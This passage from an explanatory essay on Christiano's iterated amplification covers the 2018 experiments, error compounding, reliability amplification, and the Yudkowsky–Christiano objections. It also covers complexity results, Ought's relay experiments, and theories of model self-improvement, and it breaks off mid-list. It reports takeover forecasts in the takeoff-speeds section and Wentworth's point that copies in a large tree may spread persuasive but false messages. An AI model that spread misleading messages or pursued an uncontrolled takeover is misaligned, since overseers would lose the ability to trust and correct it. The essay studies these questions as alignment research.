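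The disagreement is about whether understanding can be spread over many people who each hold a small part of it. Human organisations achieve things that no member could achieve alone, which is some evidence for Christiano's side. But their members have usually spent years learning their part, so this is weaker evidence about people who start afresh every morning. Yudkowsky's objections in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* were broader, and he doubted that any concrete version of the whole scheme would work.

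### The 2018 experiments

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei published the first test of the loop in October 2018. They used five small computer science problems whose answers they already knew how to calculate, and checked whether a model could learn to solve them without training on those answers. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), described the idea as being "in its very early stages".

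A short program took the place of the person. It could split a question into easier ones, combine the results, and look up basic facts about the problem. The last column below shows how many times the researchers had to consult the program during training.

| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Consultations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up if we repeat the same shuffle up to 63 times? | Do half of the shuffles, then the other half | 7,000 |
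| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable that is defined using other variables? | Find the values of those variables, then combine them | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values of all the entries that match a pattern add up to? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two results | 10,000 |
| Union find | What is the label of the group that a point belongs to? | Find a point closer to the label and ask about that one | 20,000 |
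| Shortest path | How many steps is it from one point in a network to another? | Find the first step, ask for the distance from there and add 1 | 24,000 |

To find where an item goes after 40 shuffles, for example, the program queries the model for the item's position after 20, then queries it again for where an item in that new position goes after another 20. At first the model's answers are random, but the program can work out two or three shuffles without them. Once the model has learned those, the program can use its answers to work out four to seven shuffles, and so on up to 63.

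The shortest-path task shows how a model can improve on its own random guesses. To find the first step of a route, the program gets one suggestion from the model and a second from either the model or a random choice of neighbouring point. It then uses the model to estimate how far each point is from the destination and keeps the closer one. The model trains on the result, which slightly improves both its next suggestions and its distance estimates.

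The researchers trained a second model to imitate how the program split and combined questions, so that they could consult the program less often. The two models together then produced most of the training answers. All of this ran at the same time, so the models and the training answers improved together.

The experiment compared amplification with ordinary supervised training, in which a model learns from the correct answers. Amplification solved all five tasks with at most a modest slowdown, needing somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question. But it used only 6,000 to 24,000 consultations per task, compared with tens of millions of correct answers for supervised training. The experiment therefore met OpenAI's stated aim of matching supervised training with less information.

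Errors can build up from level to level, because an answer to a hard question is right only if several easier answers are. Christiano and colleagues saw this in the shuffling task. The amplified system was slightly less accurate at each level than the model was at the level below, and the model was always less accurate than the amplified system it was learning from. The losses were small enough that the model still learned to answer the hardest questions.

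The experiment is good evidence that the loop can be stable when nothing outside it scores the answers. It is much weaker evidence about work like designing a transit system, because the researchers chose problems that a program can split without mistakes, and practice questions that already included every easier question the program would ask. For a real task, someone would have to work out what those easier questions are, and a person would have to do the splitting. The researchers left both to future work, and others later tried versions of the loop with language models.

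## What iterated amplification predicts about growth

Iterated amplification does not by itself predict a growth rate. Christiano specified how one round follows another and what must be true for each round to improve on the last, but not how large the improvement is, how long a round takes, or whether later rounds bring larger improvements than earlier ones. To get a growth rate, we have to add assumptions about how many copies work on a question, how well training compresses their work, how often they make mistakes, and how much extra thinking time helps. Depending on those assumptions, growth can be linear or exponential, or it can stop after a few rounds.

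### Ten copies with an hour each

Suppose that every copy thinks for an hour and can put ten questions to other copies. This is the same tree as before, with hours in place of days, so an answer represents one hour of thought in the first round, 11 in the second and 111 in the third. By the fourth round there are three levels of helpers below the copy at the top, and the whole tree holds

1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 hours.

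With perfect distillation, nobody has to run this tree. An amplified answer always takes about eleven calls, one for the copy at the top and ten for its helpers, even though the hours of thought behind each answer grow about tenfold per round.

If each new model has to learn from 10,000 amplified answers, four rounds take 340,000 calls, plus the computation for training. Running the full tree for 10,000 questions would take about 11 million calls.

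Hours of thought are not the same as capability, however. The table shows two ways they might be related.

| Round | Hours behind an answer | Test score, if each tenfold increase in hours adds one point | Relative task length, if twenty times the hours make it seven times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 11 | 1.0 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 111 | 2.0 | 21 |
| 4 | 1,111 | 3.0 | 95 |
| 7 | 1,111,111 | 6.0 | 8,500 |

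The score depends on the logarithm of the hours, as accuracy often does when a single model reasons for longer, so it grows only linearly with the number of rounds. The values in the last column grow exponentially with the number of rounds. They are based on the return that AISI measured when it gave models more tokens for cybersecurity tasks. Both relationships come from single models, and trees of copies might behave differently.

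Neither column shows self-sustaining acceleration. Each copy has ten helpers however capable the model becomes, and nothing in the scheme makes later rounds shorter. For growth to accelerate, better models would have to speed up the rounds or make good use of more helpers, which may happen but is an additional assumption. If the number of useful helpers doubled every round, for example, the hours behind an answer would grow faster than exponentially with the number of rounds.

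Growth also depends on whether the copies work in sequence. If a copy asks its helpers one at a time, each question can build on the previous answers, and all 1,111 hours can contribute to one long line of thought. If it asks all ten at once, the longest line of thought in the tree is only four hours, so for a problem that people can solve only step by step, each round adds one hour of useful thinking time.

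### How much one call can hold

Perfect distillation is the least realistic of these assumptions. A model that had learned the seventh round's answers perfectly would produce in one call an answer that would take a person about 127 years of continuous thought. But a model of fixed size does a limited amount of computation per call, so it can replace a long process only if there is a shortcut, such as a formula or a fact it can memorise. If the copies spend 1,111 hours finding a proof, the next model can memorise that proof, but proving a different theorem may take another 1,111 hours.

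Without shortcuts, each model would need about eleven times as much compute to run as the last, and the loop would get no more thought from each unit of compute than the undistilled tree. If training found enough shortcuts that each model needed only twice as much compute as the last, the hours of thought behind an answer would grow tenfold with each doubling of compute. The growth rate per unit of compute therefore depends mainly on how compressible the work is, which the theory does not specify.

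### Errors in a tree

Small errors also compound quickly. Suppose that the copies at the bottom of the tree are right 99% of the time, that the copies above them make no mistakes of their own, and that an answer is right only if all ten of the answers it depends on are right. One level up, accuracy is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Two levels up, it is about 37%. Three levels up, each answer depends on 1,000 answers at the bottom, so accuracy is about 0.004%, the same as for a chain of 1,000 steps that are each right 99% of the time.

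Real trees could do better, since a copy may notice that two answers conflict or may not need all ten. They could also do worse, because every copy can make its own mistakes and distillation adds more. Losses stayed small in the 2018 experiments, but those problems needed only a few correct subanswers at a time.

### Reliability amplification

Christiano called the remedy "reliability amplification". In the simplest version, three copies discuss a decision, and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the group picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. Like majority voting on the steps of a chain, this reduces a 1% failure rate to about 0.03%, if two good copies can always outvote a bad one.

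Suppose we take a majority vote of three for every subanswer in the ten-copy tree. An amplified answer then takes 31 calls instead of eleven. If the copies at the bottom are wrong 1% of the time, the answers one level up are wrong about 0.3% of the time, and those two levels up about 0.03%. But if the copies at the bottom are wrong 5% of the time, the error rate rises to 7% one level up and 13% two levels up. Every round makes the answers less reliable unless the error rate at the bottom is below about 3.5%, in which case the loop can run for many rounds without losing reliability.

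As with a chain, voting doesn't correct mistakes that the copies share. Christiano pointed out several other ways in which his problem is harder than ordinary error correction:

- There may be many good answers. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and copies with different good answers can't agree among themselves, the vote does not single out the bad one. The failure rate then stays at 1%.
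- A plan may take many decisions. If the group adopts one copy's plan, the others may not understand it well enough to take over when that copy fails.
- A bad copy may be much more capable than the good ones, and so have far more influence on the discussion.
- Copies that spend time on criticising each other have less time for the question.

So reliability has a price in capability. Christiano wrote the condition for making progress on both as

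Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

where capability amplification adds Δ′ to capability and multiplies the error rate by R′, while reliability amplification subtracts Δ from capability and divides the error rate by R. For example, suppose that a round of capability amplification adds 10 points and makes errors ten times as common, and that a round of reliability amplification costs 3 points and makes them five times as rare. Undoing the tenfold increase takes about 1.4 rounds of reliability amplification, which cost 4.3 points, so the net gain is 5.7 points. If reliability amplification only made errors a third rarer (R = 1.5), undoing the increase would take 5.7 rounds and cost 17 points. The system would then have to become either less capable or less reliable.

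Christiano thought the condition was "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing". He wrote that cascading failures could be fatal to the whole approach if reliability amplification didn't work well.

### The ceiling, and a Go program that stops improving

Even without errors, the scheme has an upper limit. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, which prints Yudkowsky's 2018 objections with Christiano's replies, Christiano agrees that amplification does no better than "let the human think for arbitrarily long". He does not consider this a serious problem, because he expects people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each works only for a short time.

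Yudkowsky's example of a ceiling is a neural network that plays Go and chooses somewhat better moves if it runs for longer. Someone might train a second network to jump straight to the state that the first reaches after 100 steps, run the second for another 200 steps, and so on. But if the original network stops improving after a certain number of steps, every successor converges on the same quality of play, and distillation only makes it get there faster. According to Yudkowsky, AlphaGo did not have this problem because the rules of Go determined who had won, whereas a pure amplification loop has only its own evaluation of whether it is improving.

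A loop like this could improve rapidly for a few rounds and then level off, so its early progress would be poor evidence about its later progress. Christiano's reply amounts to claiming that people, unlike the Go network, have a very high ceiling. Yudkowsky agreed that a civilisation of long-lived Paul Christianos could do well, but noted that Christiano's proposal used people who work for a day, because training would need too many examples for each to take a month.

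### Inventing calculus-based methods from algebra

Yudkowsky also doubted that short-lived copies could combine their work. He imagined agents who start out knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and stop running when the day ends. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives. People can picture a second derivative as acceleration, but they need to understand the mathematics to design with this method.

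Yudkowsky accepted that the agents could reach that result by mechanically carrying out the steps of a smarter program. But like a dog trained to operate a computer, they would not understand what the program was doing, so their good intentions would not influence it.

Christiano replied that the obvious way to settle the question was to run an experiment, though not this exact one, because developing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. He expected amplification could do things he thought were harder than inventing the method. On alignment, he wanted to start with weak agents that were not optimising for anything harmful, and to combine them in ways that added capability without introducing harmful optimisation. He did not claim that every system made of aligned parts is aligned.

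The new algorithms that AI systems now develop do not settle the dispute, because those systems learned calculus during training. A group may be unable to acquire a concept that is too complicated for any member to learn, as in the example of the relativity textbook. If so, growth stops at the hardest concept that one copy can master in its time limit, and longer time limits would help more than additional rounds.

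A further objection is that imitating a person exactly would require an extremely powerful AI before the first round of the loop. Yudkowsky argued that it is harder to imitate someone exactly than to outperform them. For example, a program that imitated a great Go player so well that a scholar couldn't tell the difference would be harder to build than one that could beat that player. Christiano agreed that exact imitation was implausible and said the scheme had to work with imperfect imitations, which he hoped would make only harmless mistakes.

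They disagreed less about how much slowdown was acceptable. One version of the scheme they discussed would have trained a million predictors and compared them. Christiano agreed that a millionfold slowdown would be unacceptable, and thought that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly make the approach fail, because less careful competitors would get ahead.

### Where the added capability comes from

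The AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that if amplification could efficiently turn any weak policy into a stronger one, we could apply it repeatedly to a neural network with random weights and end up with an arbitrarily capable system. Access to a weaker policy therefore doesn't by itself make it easier to build a stronger one. The added capability has to come from somewhere else, such as the person doing the coordinating or a large amount of time and computation.

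The 2018 experiments started from models that answered at random, and they succeeded because a short program already specified how to split up each problem. The loop made that method fast to use. Shah was fairly optimistic about the version with a person, since someone who thinks for long enough could plausibly exceed current human performance. But the growth then depends on what the person can do with more time, and we can tell little about it from the number of rounds alone.

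A writer on the forum LessWrong argued that iterated amplification adds nothing important to imitation. An AI that learned to imitate the papers of top researchers could do the same research much faster than they can. If that were not enough, a single large step of amplification, with 100 or 1,000 imitated researchers working together, might be. A single step would also avoid the errors that build up when each model learns from the one before.

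In the ten-copy example, one step with 1,110 helpers provides as many hours of thought as four rounds with ten, but it needs 1,111 calls per answer instead of eleven. The two methods can therefore produce similar results at first, and the main benefit of iteration is that it needs fewer calls. Iteration has a clearer advantage when the imitations are poor. Another forum user replied that realistic imitations would work only in familiar situations and for a short time, and that amplification can produce better training data than any that people have collected. The original writer accepted that amplification could be valuable for very limited imitations.

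### The universality threshold

The disagreement about short-lived agents is partly about whether they are above a threshold that Christiano called universality. A kind of agent is universal if a large enough group of them, organised well, can become arbitrarily capable with more copies and more rounds, though progress might be extremely slow. Groups of agents below the threshold get stuck at some level however many copies they have.

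Ordinary computing is a reason to think the threshold could be low. An agent that can follow a few simple rules and read from and write to a shared memory can carry out any program, one step at a time. But universality in Christiano's sense requires the group to get smarter by its own efforts, so it has to find the right program before running it, and Yudkowsky's dog could never do that.

The threshold matters in practice because Christiano was willing to weaken the agents for safety. He imagined replacing the person with an "impoverished overseer" who could answer only the billion most common questions. All other questions would have to be broken down into these. If this overseer were still universal, a very long list of questions and answers would contain everything needed for arbitrarily sophisticated reasoning, except facts the group could look up. Nobody knows how short such a list could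 be, but Christiano argued that one must exist if people are universal, because a person can state only so many questions in a lifetime.

Yudkowsky suspected that Christiano's agents would be well below the threshold. He was not sure that a system of people with an IQ of 90, each living for one day, would ever invent fire or the wheel. People with ordinary abilities did invent both, which suggests that people are universal. But they had whole lifetimes and learned from each other, so the same may not be true of people who each live for only one day.

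Information lost between copies can create a similar threshold. Suppose each copy thinks for an hour and has ten helpers, but can use only 5% of its helpers' thinking. The first ten helpers then add half an hour of useful thinking, the hundred below them add a quarter of an hour, and so on, so the total never exceeds two hours, however deep the tree. If copies could use 20%, each level would add twice as much as the one above it. The threshold is 10%, at which every level adds exactly one hour.

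### What idealised versions could solve

Theorists have also asked which problems the scheme could solve if everything worked perfectly. They sort problems by how the resources a computer needs grow with the length of the question. P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, which means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE contains those it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. EXP contains those it can solve in exponential time, and R contains every yes-or-no problem that some program always answers correctly, with no limit on time or memory.

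Geoffrey Irving and colleagues introduced this approach in 2018 to analyse debate, a scheme in which two AI systems argue and a person judges. They modelled the person as a program that can solve only problems in P, and showed that with optimal play, debate can give correct answers to any problem in PSPACE. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Evan Hubinger applied the same method to amplification. A perfect imitation of the person can solve only problems in P. Hubinger proved that amplification reaches PSPACE when the copies exchange ordinary text, and later raised this to EXP in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020). If the messages can also contain pointers to text of any length, amplification reaches R. These results are lower bounds, so the schemes could in principle solve harder problems.

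A simple game shows how amplification gets from P to PSPACE. Two players take turns choosing "yes" or "no", and after forty choices a simple rule determines the winner. A copy works out who wins with best play by asking one helper what happens after "yes" and another what happens after "no", then picking the better result for whoever is moving. Each copy does only a moment's work, but after about forty rounds with perfect distillation, the model correctly answers a question that depends on about a trillion possible games.

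Here the work behind an answer grows exponentially, doubling every round. But the result requires a model that can give the correct answer in one quick call. If PSPACE contains problems outside P, as theorists believe, no fast model can do this for every game of this kind as the games get longer.

The proof for EXP needs even more rounds. To find a computer's state after a given number of steps, a copy asks other copies for the computer's state one step earlier. If the computer runs for 2⁴⁰ steps, the tree has about a trillion levels, and because each round of amplification adds one level, reaching the answer this way would take about a trillion rounds. The theorem shows that the ideal limit can reach the answer, but it doesn't show whether a real loop could do so in a useful time.

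A reader of Hubinger's essay similarly argued that if no physical machine can solve problems outside P, no real training process can produce the ideal models in the proofs, so safety arguments that assume ideal models don't apply to real ones. Another reader replied that ideal behaviour is still worth knowing about, and that complexity classes are a loose analogy for human ability. A person can solve a short logic puzzle of a type that is hard in general, but can't multiply a trillion numbers, although that problem is in P. The complexity results are good evidence that splitting up questions can help enormously in principle, but they don't show how much a model improves in one round.

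### Splitting problems among people

The most direct test of the assumption behind amplification is to give parts of a problem to people who can't see the rest. Ben Goldhaber, Owain Evans and colleagues at Ought, a research nonprofit, tried a version of this in late 2018. Each volunteer worked on a mathematical programming problem for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone who had never seen them. A volunteer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a problem.

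The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. The longest attempt passed through 41 people and failed, probably because of one wrong line of code that nobody found in their ten minutes. One participant recalled sometimes needing the whole ten minutes just to read the notes. The work went much better when the notes ended with a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which a newcomer could do without understanding the whole problem.

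This is weaker evidence against splitting than it might appear. Each problem received only about 72 minutes of work on average, so in many attempts one person working alone might not have finished either. The volunteers also had little practice with the format. Goldhaber and Evans concluded that relays of inexperienced people are probably less efficient than individuals, but they did not compare the two rigorously.

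Ought (2020) then tested whether people could judge an argument by checking its steps separately. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims, and those with quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against the smaller claims. Participants who had not read the review each judged single steps, and the method accepted a claim only if every step seemed valid.

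| What the judges saw | Accuracy over 49 claims |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 65% |
| Smaller claims as well | 69% |

With the deepest trees, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones, so splitting up the argument conveyed some information. But the researchers chose the rule for combining the judges' opinions after seeing the results. With another reasonable rule, accuracy for the deepest trees fell to 59%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought could not show that the deeper trees were better than the shallower ones.

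Some mistakes happened because context was hard to pass on. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", but meant that they were immature adults. This was clear from several places in the review, but not from any short quotation. In an amplification tree, each copy would face the same problem whenever the meaning of its piece depended on the rest.

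### Wentworth's comparison with bureaucracies

The alignment researcher John Wentworth considered results like these predictable. In a 2022 essay that he labelled an uharitable rant, he compared HCH to an infinite bureaucracy and argued that anyone who has worked at a company knows how badly people divide up intellectual work. Most bureaucrats already mean well, so good intentions would not fix the problem. For example, a business owner and a lawyer usually write a worse contract together than a business owner who knows the law would alone, despite centuries of practice and a strong incentive to do better.

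Wentworth also suggested that a very large tree would select for persuasive messages. If a copy near the bottom ignores its question and reports that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else, other copies may pass the message on. The messages that copies feel most compelled to repeat travel furthest, whether or not they are true. Errors like this are not independent, so majority voting would not remove them.

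Shah had predicted that the relay format would do badly, partly because ten minutes is so short, but was more hopeful about amplification. All the copies in a tree can come from the same model, so developers only need to work out once how the copies can cooperate well, whereas a company has to train every employee. Identical copies should also have less office politics. And after 100 rounds in which each copy asks two questions, the tree represents about 2¹⁰⁰ agents, which might use strategies that no human organisation has tried. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that there was no particular reason to expect this trend to reverse at enormous sizes.

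Shah seems right about shared training, which is an advantage over companies, but it doesn't help with context that is too long or subtle to pass on. An engineer who agreed with Wentworth said that a team of ten can design a better device than one person, but only because its members constantly explain their work to each other. If 100 people each spent a tenth of the time, the project would collapse. In that case, the hours given to each copy matter more than the number of copies, and the sum of 1,111 hours greatly overstates what the tree can do.

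MAKER solved a million-move Tower of Hanoi problem, which shows that very small pieces can be enough when someone supplies a good way to split the problem. Whether they are enough probably depends on the kind of work, so the same loop could grow quickly in one field and stall in another. According to Wentworth, Christiano said in 2019 that he would return to more foundational research if Ought's experiments failed, and by 2022 he had largely done so.

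### Christiano's separate forecast of a gradual takeoff

Christiano also made a well-known forecast of how quickly AI will change the world, which people can easily mistake for a prediction of iterated amplification. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that human-level AI would probably develop gradually. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build slightly worse AI first, and that AI will already transform the economy.

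*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports Christiano's forecast that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% in recent decades, and a one-year doubling means 100%. This "gradual" growth is still super-exponential, because its percentage rate keeps rising. Christiano also gave about a one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff, in which the four-year doubling never happens.

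Yudkowsky expected something much more sudden, with economic growth staying near 5% a year until an AI kills everyone. The disagreement is about whether weaker AI systems will have large economic effects before stronger ones arrive. It doesn't depend on whether developers train those systems by amplification, and neither forecast includes an estimate of the gain from each round of the loop. If the four-year doubling happens, it will support Christiano's view of how technology spreads through the economy, even if people never learn to split up hard problems well.

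## Whether a system can learn anything from its own output

In iterated amplification, each model trains on answers that its predecessor helped to produce. Information theory seems to imply that no such loop can teach a model anything, because processing data cannot add information about the world, but this objection needs to be stated more carefully. A system with no weather reports from Mongolia can't work out whether it rained there on a given day, even if it thinks for a year, but it might well prove a new theorem in that time.

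### The data-processing objection

The theorem behind the objection is called the data-processing inequality. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, apply it to a system that tries to work out an unknown mechanism M from observations D and background knowledge B. If Y is the system's conclusion, then

I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; D, B)

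Here I is mutual information, the number of bits of information one thing contains about another. However long the system thinks, its conclusion can't contain more information about M than the observations and background knowledge did.

Zenil and colleagues also work out what happens when a model trains on its own output. A language model defines a probability distribution Q over texts. If a successor with distribution R trains to predict texts drawn from Q, its average loss is

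H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

The entropy H(Q) doesn't depend on the successor. D(Q‖R), which measures how far R is from Q, is zero when R = Q and positive otherwise. A perfectly trained successor is therefore an exact copy of the old model. If the old model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, so does the copy. Imperfect training would change the model, but there is no reason to expect the changes to improve it.

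### How much outside correction a loop needs

Suppose that a share α of each round's training target comes from an outside distribution P, such as human writing, and the rest comes from the current model:

Qₜ₊₁ = αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ

Each round multiplies what remains of the model's original error by 1 − αₜ. If the share αₜ is always 10%, about 1% of the error is left after 44 rounds. Zenil and colleagues show that the error still falls towards zero when the share shrinks towards zero, as long as the shares add up to infinity. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, 1% of the error is left after 99 rounds. Shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on add up to about 0.64, so the error never falls below half its original size.

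So outside correction can become rarer, but its total influence must not run out. Zenil and colleagues present this as a correction to the stronger claim that the share of outside correction must stay above a fixed minimum. Even with enough correction, the model only converges on P. If P is human writing, the model ends up imitating it perfectly, and improving on human writing requires something that selects better answers.

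### Model collapse

Another problem is that real training uses a limited sample of text, so rare words can disappear. Suppose that one word in a thousand is "heron" and that the next model learns only from 1,000 words of the current model's output. The sample has a 37% chance of not containing "heron", and if it doesn't, the new model and all its successors lose the word. In the simple case that Zenil and colleagues analyse, diversity, measured as the chance that two random outputs differ, falls by an average fraction of 1/N per round, where N is the number of items in the sample. With 1,000 items, half of the diversity is gone after about 700 rounds.

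Researchers call this kind of decay model collapse. As *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) recounts, Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on generated data lose the rare parts of the original distribution and drift towards degenerate output. This collapse can be slow. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) found that, in simple cases, the time a model takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word appeared in the original text.

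The early experiments usually replaced the real data with generated data in every round. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) confirmed that this tends to lead to collapse, then showed that models avoid it if developers keep the original data and add each generation's output to it. This held for a range of model sizes and architectures. According to *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025), many studies have found that the error stays bounded when developers add to the original data instead of discarding it.

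The real data can become a fairly small part of the mix. If every generation adds as much text as the original corpus contained, only a tenth of the total is real after nine generations. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes a stricter theoretical result, in which a non-negligible share of the data must remain real, but developers who keep their old data can meet that condition too. Model collapse is therefore a reason to train carefully and only a weak argument against self-improvement, though avoiding collapse is not enough to make a system improve.

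### What a limited reasoner can learn by thinking

The data-processing inequality does not account for how hard a conclusion is to reach. Zenil and colleagues give the example of a long list that contains a single 1 among zeros. The list determines where the 1 is, but someone who has time to read only part of it may not find it. Reading further can therefore teach the reader more, even though it adds no information to the list. With 1,024 positions, specifying the location takes 10 bits. Reading half the list yields an average of 5.5 bits about the location, and reading all of it yields 10.

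The rules of chess fit on a page and determine the result of every position under perfect play, though nobody can work through all the positions. A reasoner with unlimited computing power could, so it would learn nothing from playing. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules and reached superhuman strength by playing itself. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that AlphaZero's weights hold megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. Yet by standard measures of information it learned almost nothing, because a short program containing the rules and the training method could regenerate the weights.

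They propose a measure called epiplexity that takes the learner's limits into account. Given some data X and a time limit T, consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data within the limit, and choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The term |P| is the program's length in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to specify the data given the program. Epiplexity is the length of the best program. It measures how much structure the learner can extract in the time allowed, and the remaining bits look random to that learner. Epiplexity can be roughly estimated by training a model on the data and adding up the differences between its loss at each step and its final loss.

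Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on rows of 64 cells, each either on or off. A fixed rule updates each cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Language models had to predict the row after 48 updates. With one rule, they quickly learned everything there was to learn. With another, they made no progress, because the results looked random. With a third, they kept improving throughout training and extracted far more structure. All three rules are equally short, so the difference came from how complicated their consequences are. When a model had enough computing power to write out the intermediate rows, it could apply the third rule directly, and the measured epiplexity fell sharply.

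The proofs are weaker than the experiments because they assume that certain cryptographic functions exist and guarantee only that the amount of structure can grow with the logarithm of the size of the data. Epiplexity also measures how much structure a model learns, not whether that structure is useful for a particular task. But the experiments and AlphaZero are enough to answer the general objection. A system can gain usable knowledge from its own computation if that knowledge follows from what it already has. It can't get facts that don't follow, such as yesterday's weather in Mongolia or the random function in Christiano's example of an obstruction.

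Zenil and colleagues largely agree. They accept that AlphaZero improved, but deny that its loop was closed in the relevant sense, because the rules of chess determined who had won regardless of what the model predicted. They object to loops in which the same model supplies the answers, the training target and the judgement. In such a loop, a high score may mean only that the model's outputs are consistent with one another.

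### Judging an answer and producing one

A model can still learn from its own judgement if it is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. For example, checking a completed sudoku is much easier than solving one. A successor trained only on answers that passed a check doesn't imitate everything the old model produced, so the best successor is no longer a copy.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this advantage with the generation–verification gap. If J is the average score of a set of answers, f is the model that produces them and g is the model that checks them, then

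gap(f, g) = J(answers from f that g favours) − J(all answers from f)

Suppose a model answers a certain question correctly 40% of the time. When it checks its own answers, it accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 36 correct ones and 18 wrong ones, so two thirds of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of about 27 points from checking. If training a successor on the accepted answers loses two of those points, the successor is correct about 65% of the time. In general, a round improves accuracy by at least the gain from checking minus the loss in training.

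The next round may go much worse. Every wrong answer in the training data had passed the check, so the successor has learned to make mistakes that the old model couldn't detect. If it judges answers the same way, it accepts nearly all of these mistakes again, and the gap is close to zero. Checks would keep removing mistakes only if their errors were independent each round. Song and colleagues found that the gap nearly vanished within two or three rounds, while the answers became less varied.

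Majority voting can also serve as the check. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes the gap as positive when the answer chosen from several attempts is right more often than a single attempt. If the correct answer comes up 40% of the time and the rest are spread across many wrong answers, the most common answer will usually be correct. But once a model has learned to give the majority answer every time, further voting doesn't improve its answers.

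Some tasks have no gap to begin with. On trivia questions, the largest Qwen-2 model in the study by Song and colleagues answered 41% correctly, and checking its own answers added less than half a percentage point. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognise it either. On small sudoku puzzles, checking raised the same model's accuracy from 9% to 26%, but it didn't help the smaller models, which apparently couldn't reason well enough to check a solution. So a model may gain nothing from checking its answers even when a task is easy to check in principle.

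When Song and colleagues varied the answering model and the checker separately, the gap grew with the strength of the checker and shrank as the answering model got stronger, because its remaining mistakes were harder to spot. For some checking methods, the share of possible improvement that a model could achieve rose steadily with the compute used for its original training. Larger models may therefore gain more from self-training, but that compute comes from outside the self-training process. For self-training to compound, each round would have to improve the checking as well as the answers.

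### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain one way a model can contain better answers than it usually gives. A model chooses one word at a time, and the most likely first word may not begin the most likely answer. Suppose a model starts with "yes" 60% of the time and then chooses evenly among ten endings, so each of those answers has a probability of 6%. It starts with "no" the other 40% of the time and then continues the same way in 90% of cases, so that answer has a probability of 36%. If the model always takes the most likely next word, it starts with "yes" and misses the most likely answer.

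A model can easily calculate the probability of any given answer, but finding the most probable one is NP-hard in the worst case, which means no known method can do it quickly for every model and question. A practical method is to sample, say, 50 answers and keep the most probable. Huang and colleagues found that this often improved accuracy across seven models and six tasks, because correct answers tended to have higher probabilities. They use the term "sharpening" for training a model to give its highest-rated answers directly.

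The model must already produce good answers often enough for sampling to find them. If the best answer has a probability of one in a thousand, 50 samples contain it only about 5% of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that methods that train on filtered samples depend on this coverage, and that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can partly avoid the limit. Sharpening ends when the model always gives the answer it rates highest. If that answer is wrong, sharpening makes the mistake more frequent.

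### Gains that shrink as the gap closes

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, turn this into a theory of growth. They measure the model's average uncertainty about a single answer, Uₛ, and about the best answer it can select from several, Uᵥ. Lower values are better. Both fall at a rate that depends on the gap between them:

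dUₛ/dt = −αE,  dUᵥ/dt = −βE

E increases with the gap, and α and β are constants that set how fast the solver and the verifier improve. If E is proportional to the gap and α is larger than β, the gap closes exponentially and both quantities level off.

For example, suppose that Uₛ starts at 1.0 and Uᵥ at 0.6, and that the solver improves twice as fast as the verifier. By the time the gap has halved, Uₛ has fallen from 1.0 to 0.6. It falls by another 0.2 over the next period of the same length, then by 0.1 over the one after that, and never gets below 0.2. The gains keep halving, as they did in the designer example. If the verifier hadn't improved at all, Uₛ would have stopped at 0.6.

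The curves fitted ten passes of training well for a small model called Phi-4-mini. This is modest support for the explanation, since many processes that level off follow a similar curve, and Sun and colleagues call the theory phenomenological, meaning that they didn't derive it from how neural networks work. The gains also shrink only because the theory assumes that α is larger than β, so the solver improves faster than the verifier. If both improved at the same rate, the gap would stay constant and progress would continue at a steady rate. If the verifier improved faster, the gap would widen and progress would accelerate, at least until the uncertainty ran out. The theory therefore doesn't show that self-training must level off. Help from a stronger outside model can also raise the limit, and the theory predicts that the timing of this help hardly matters.

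### Schaul's three conditions

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, considers a system that receives nothing from outside once it has started. Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that an agent in such a system can master any desired capability if it meets three conditions:

- The feedback has to be informative and has to agree with what an outside observer would count as better.
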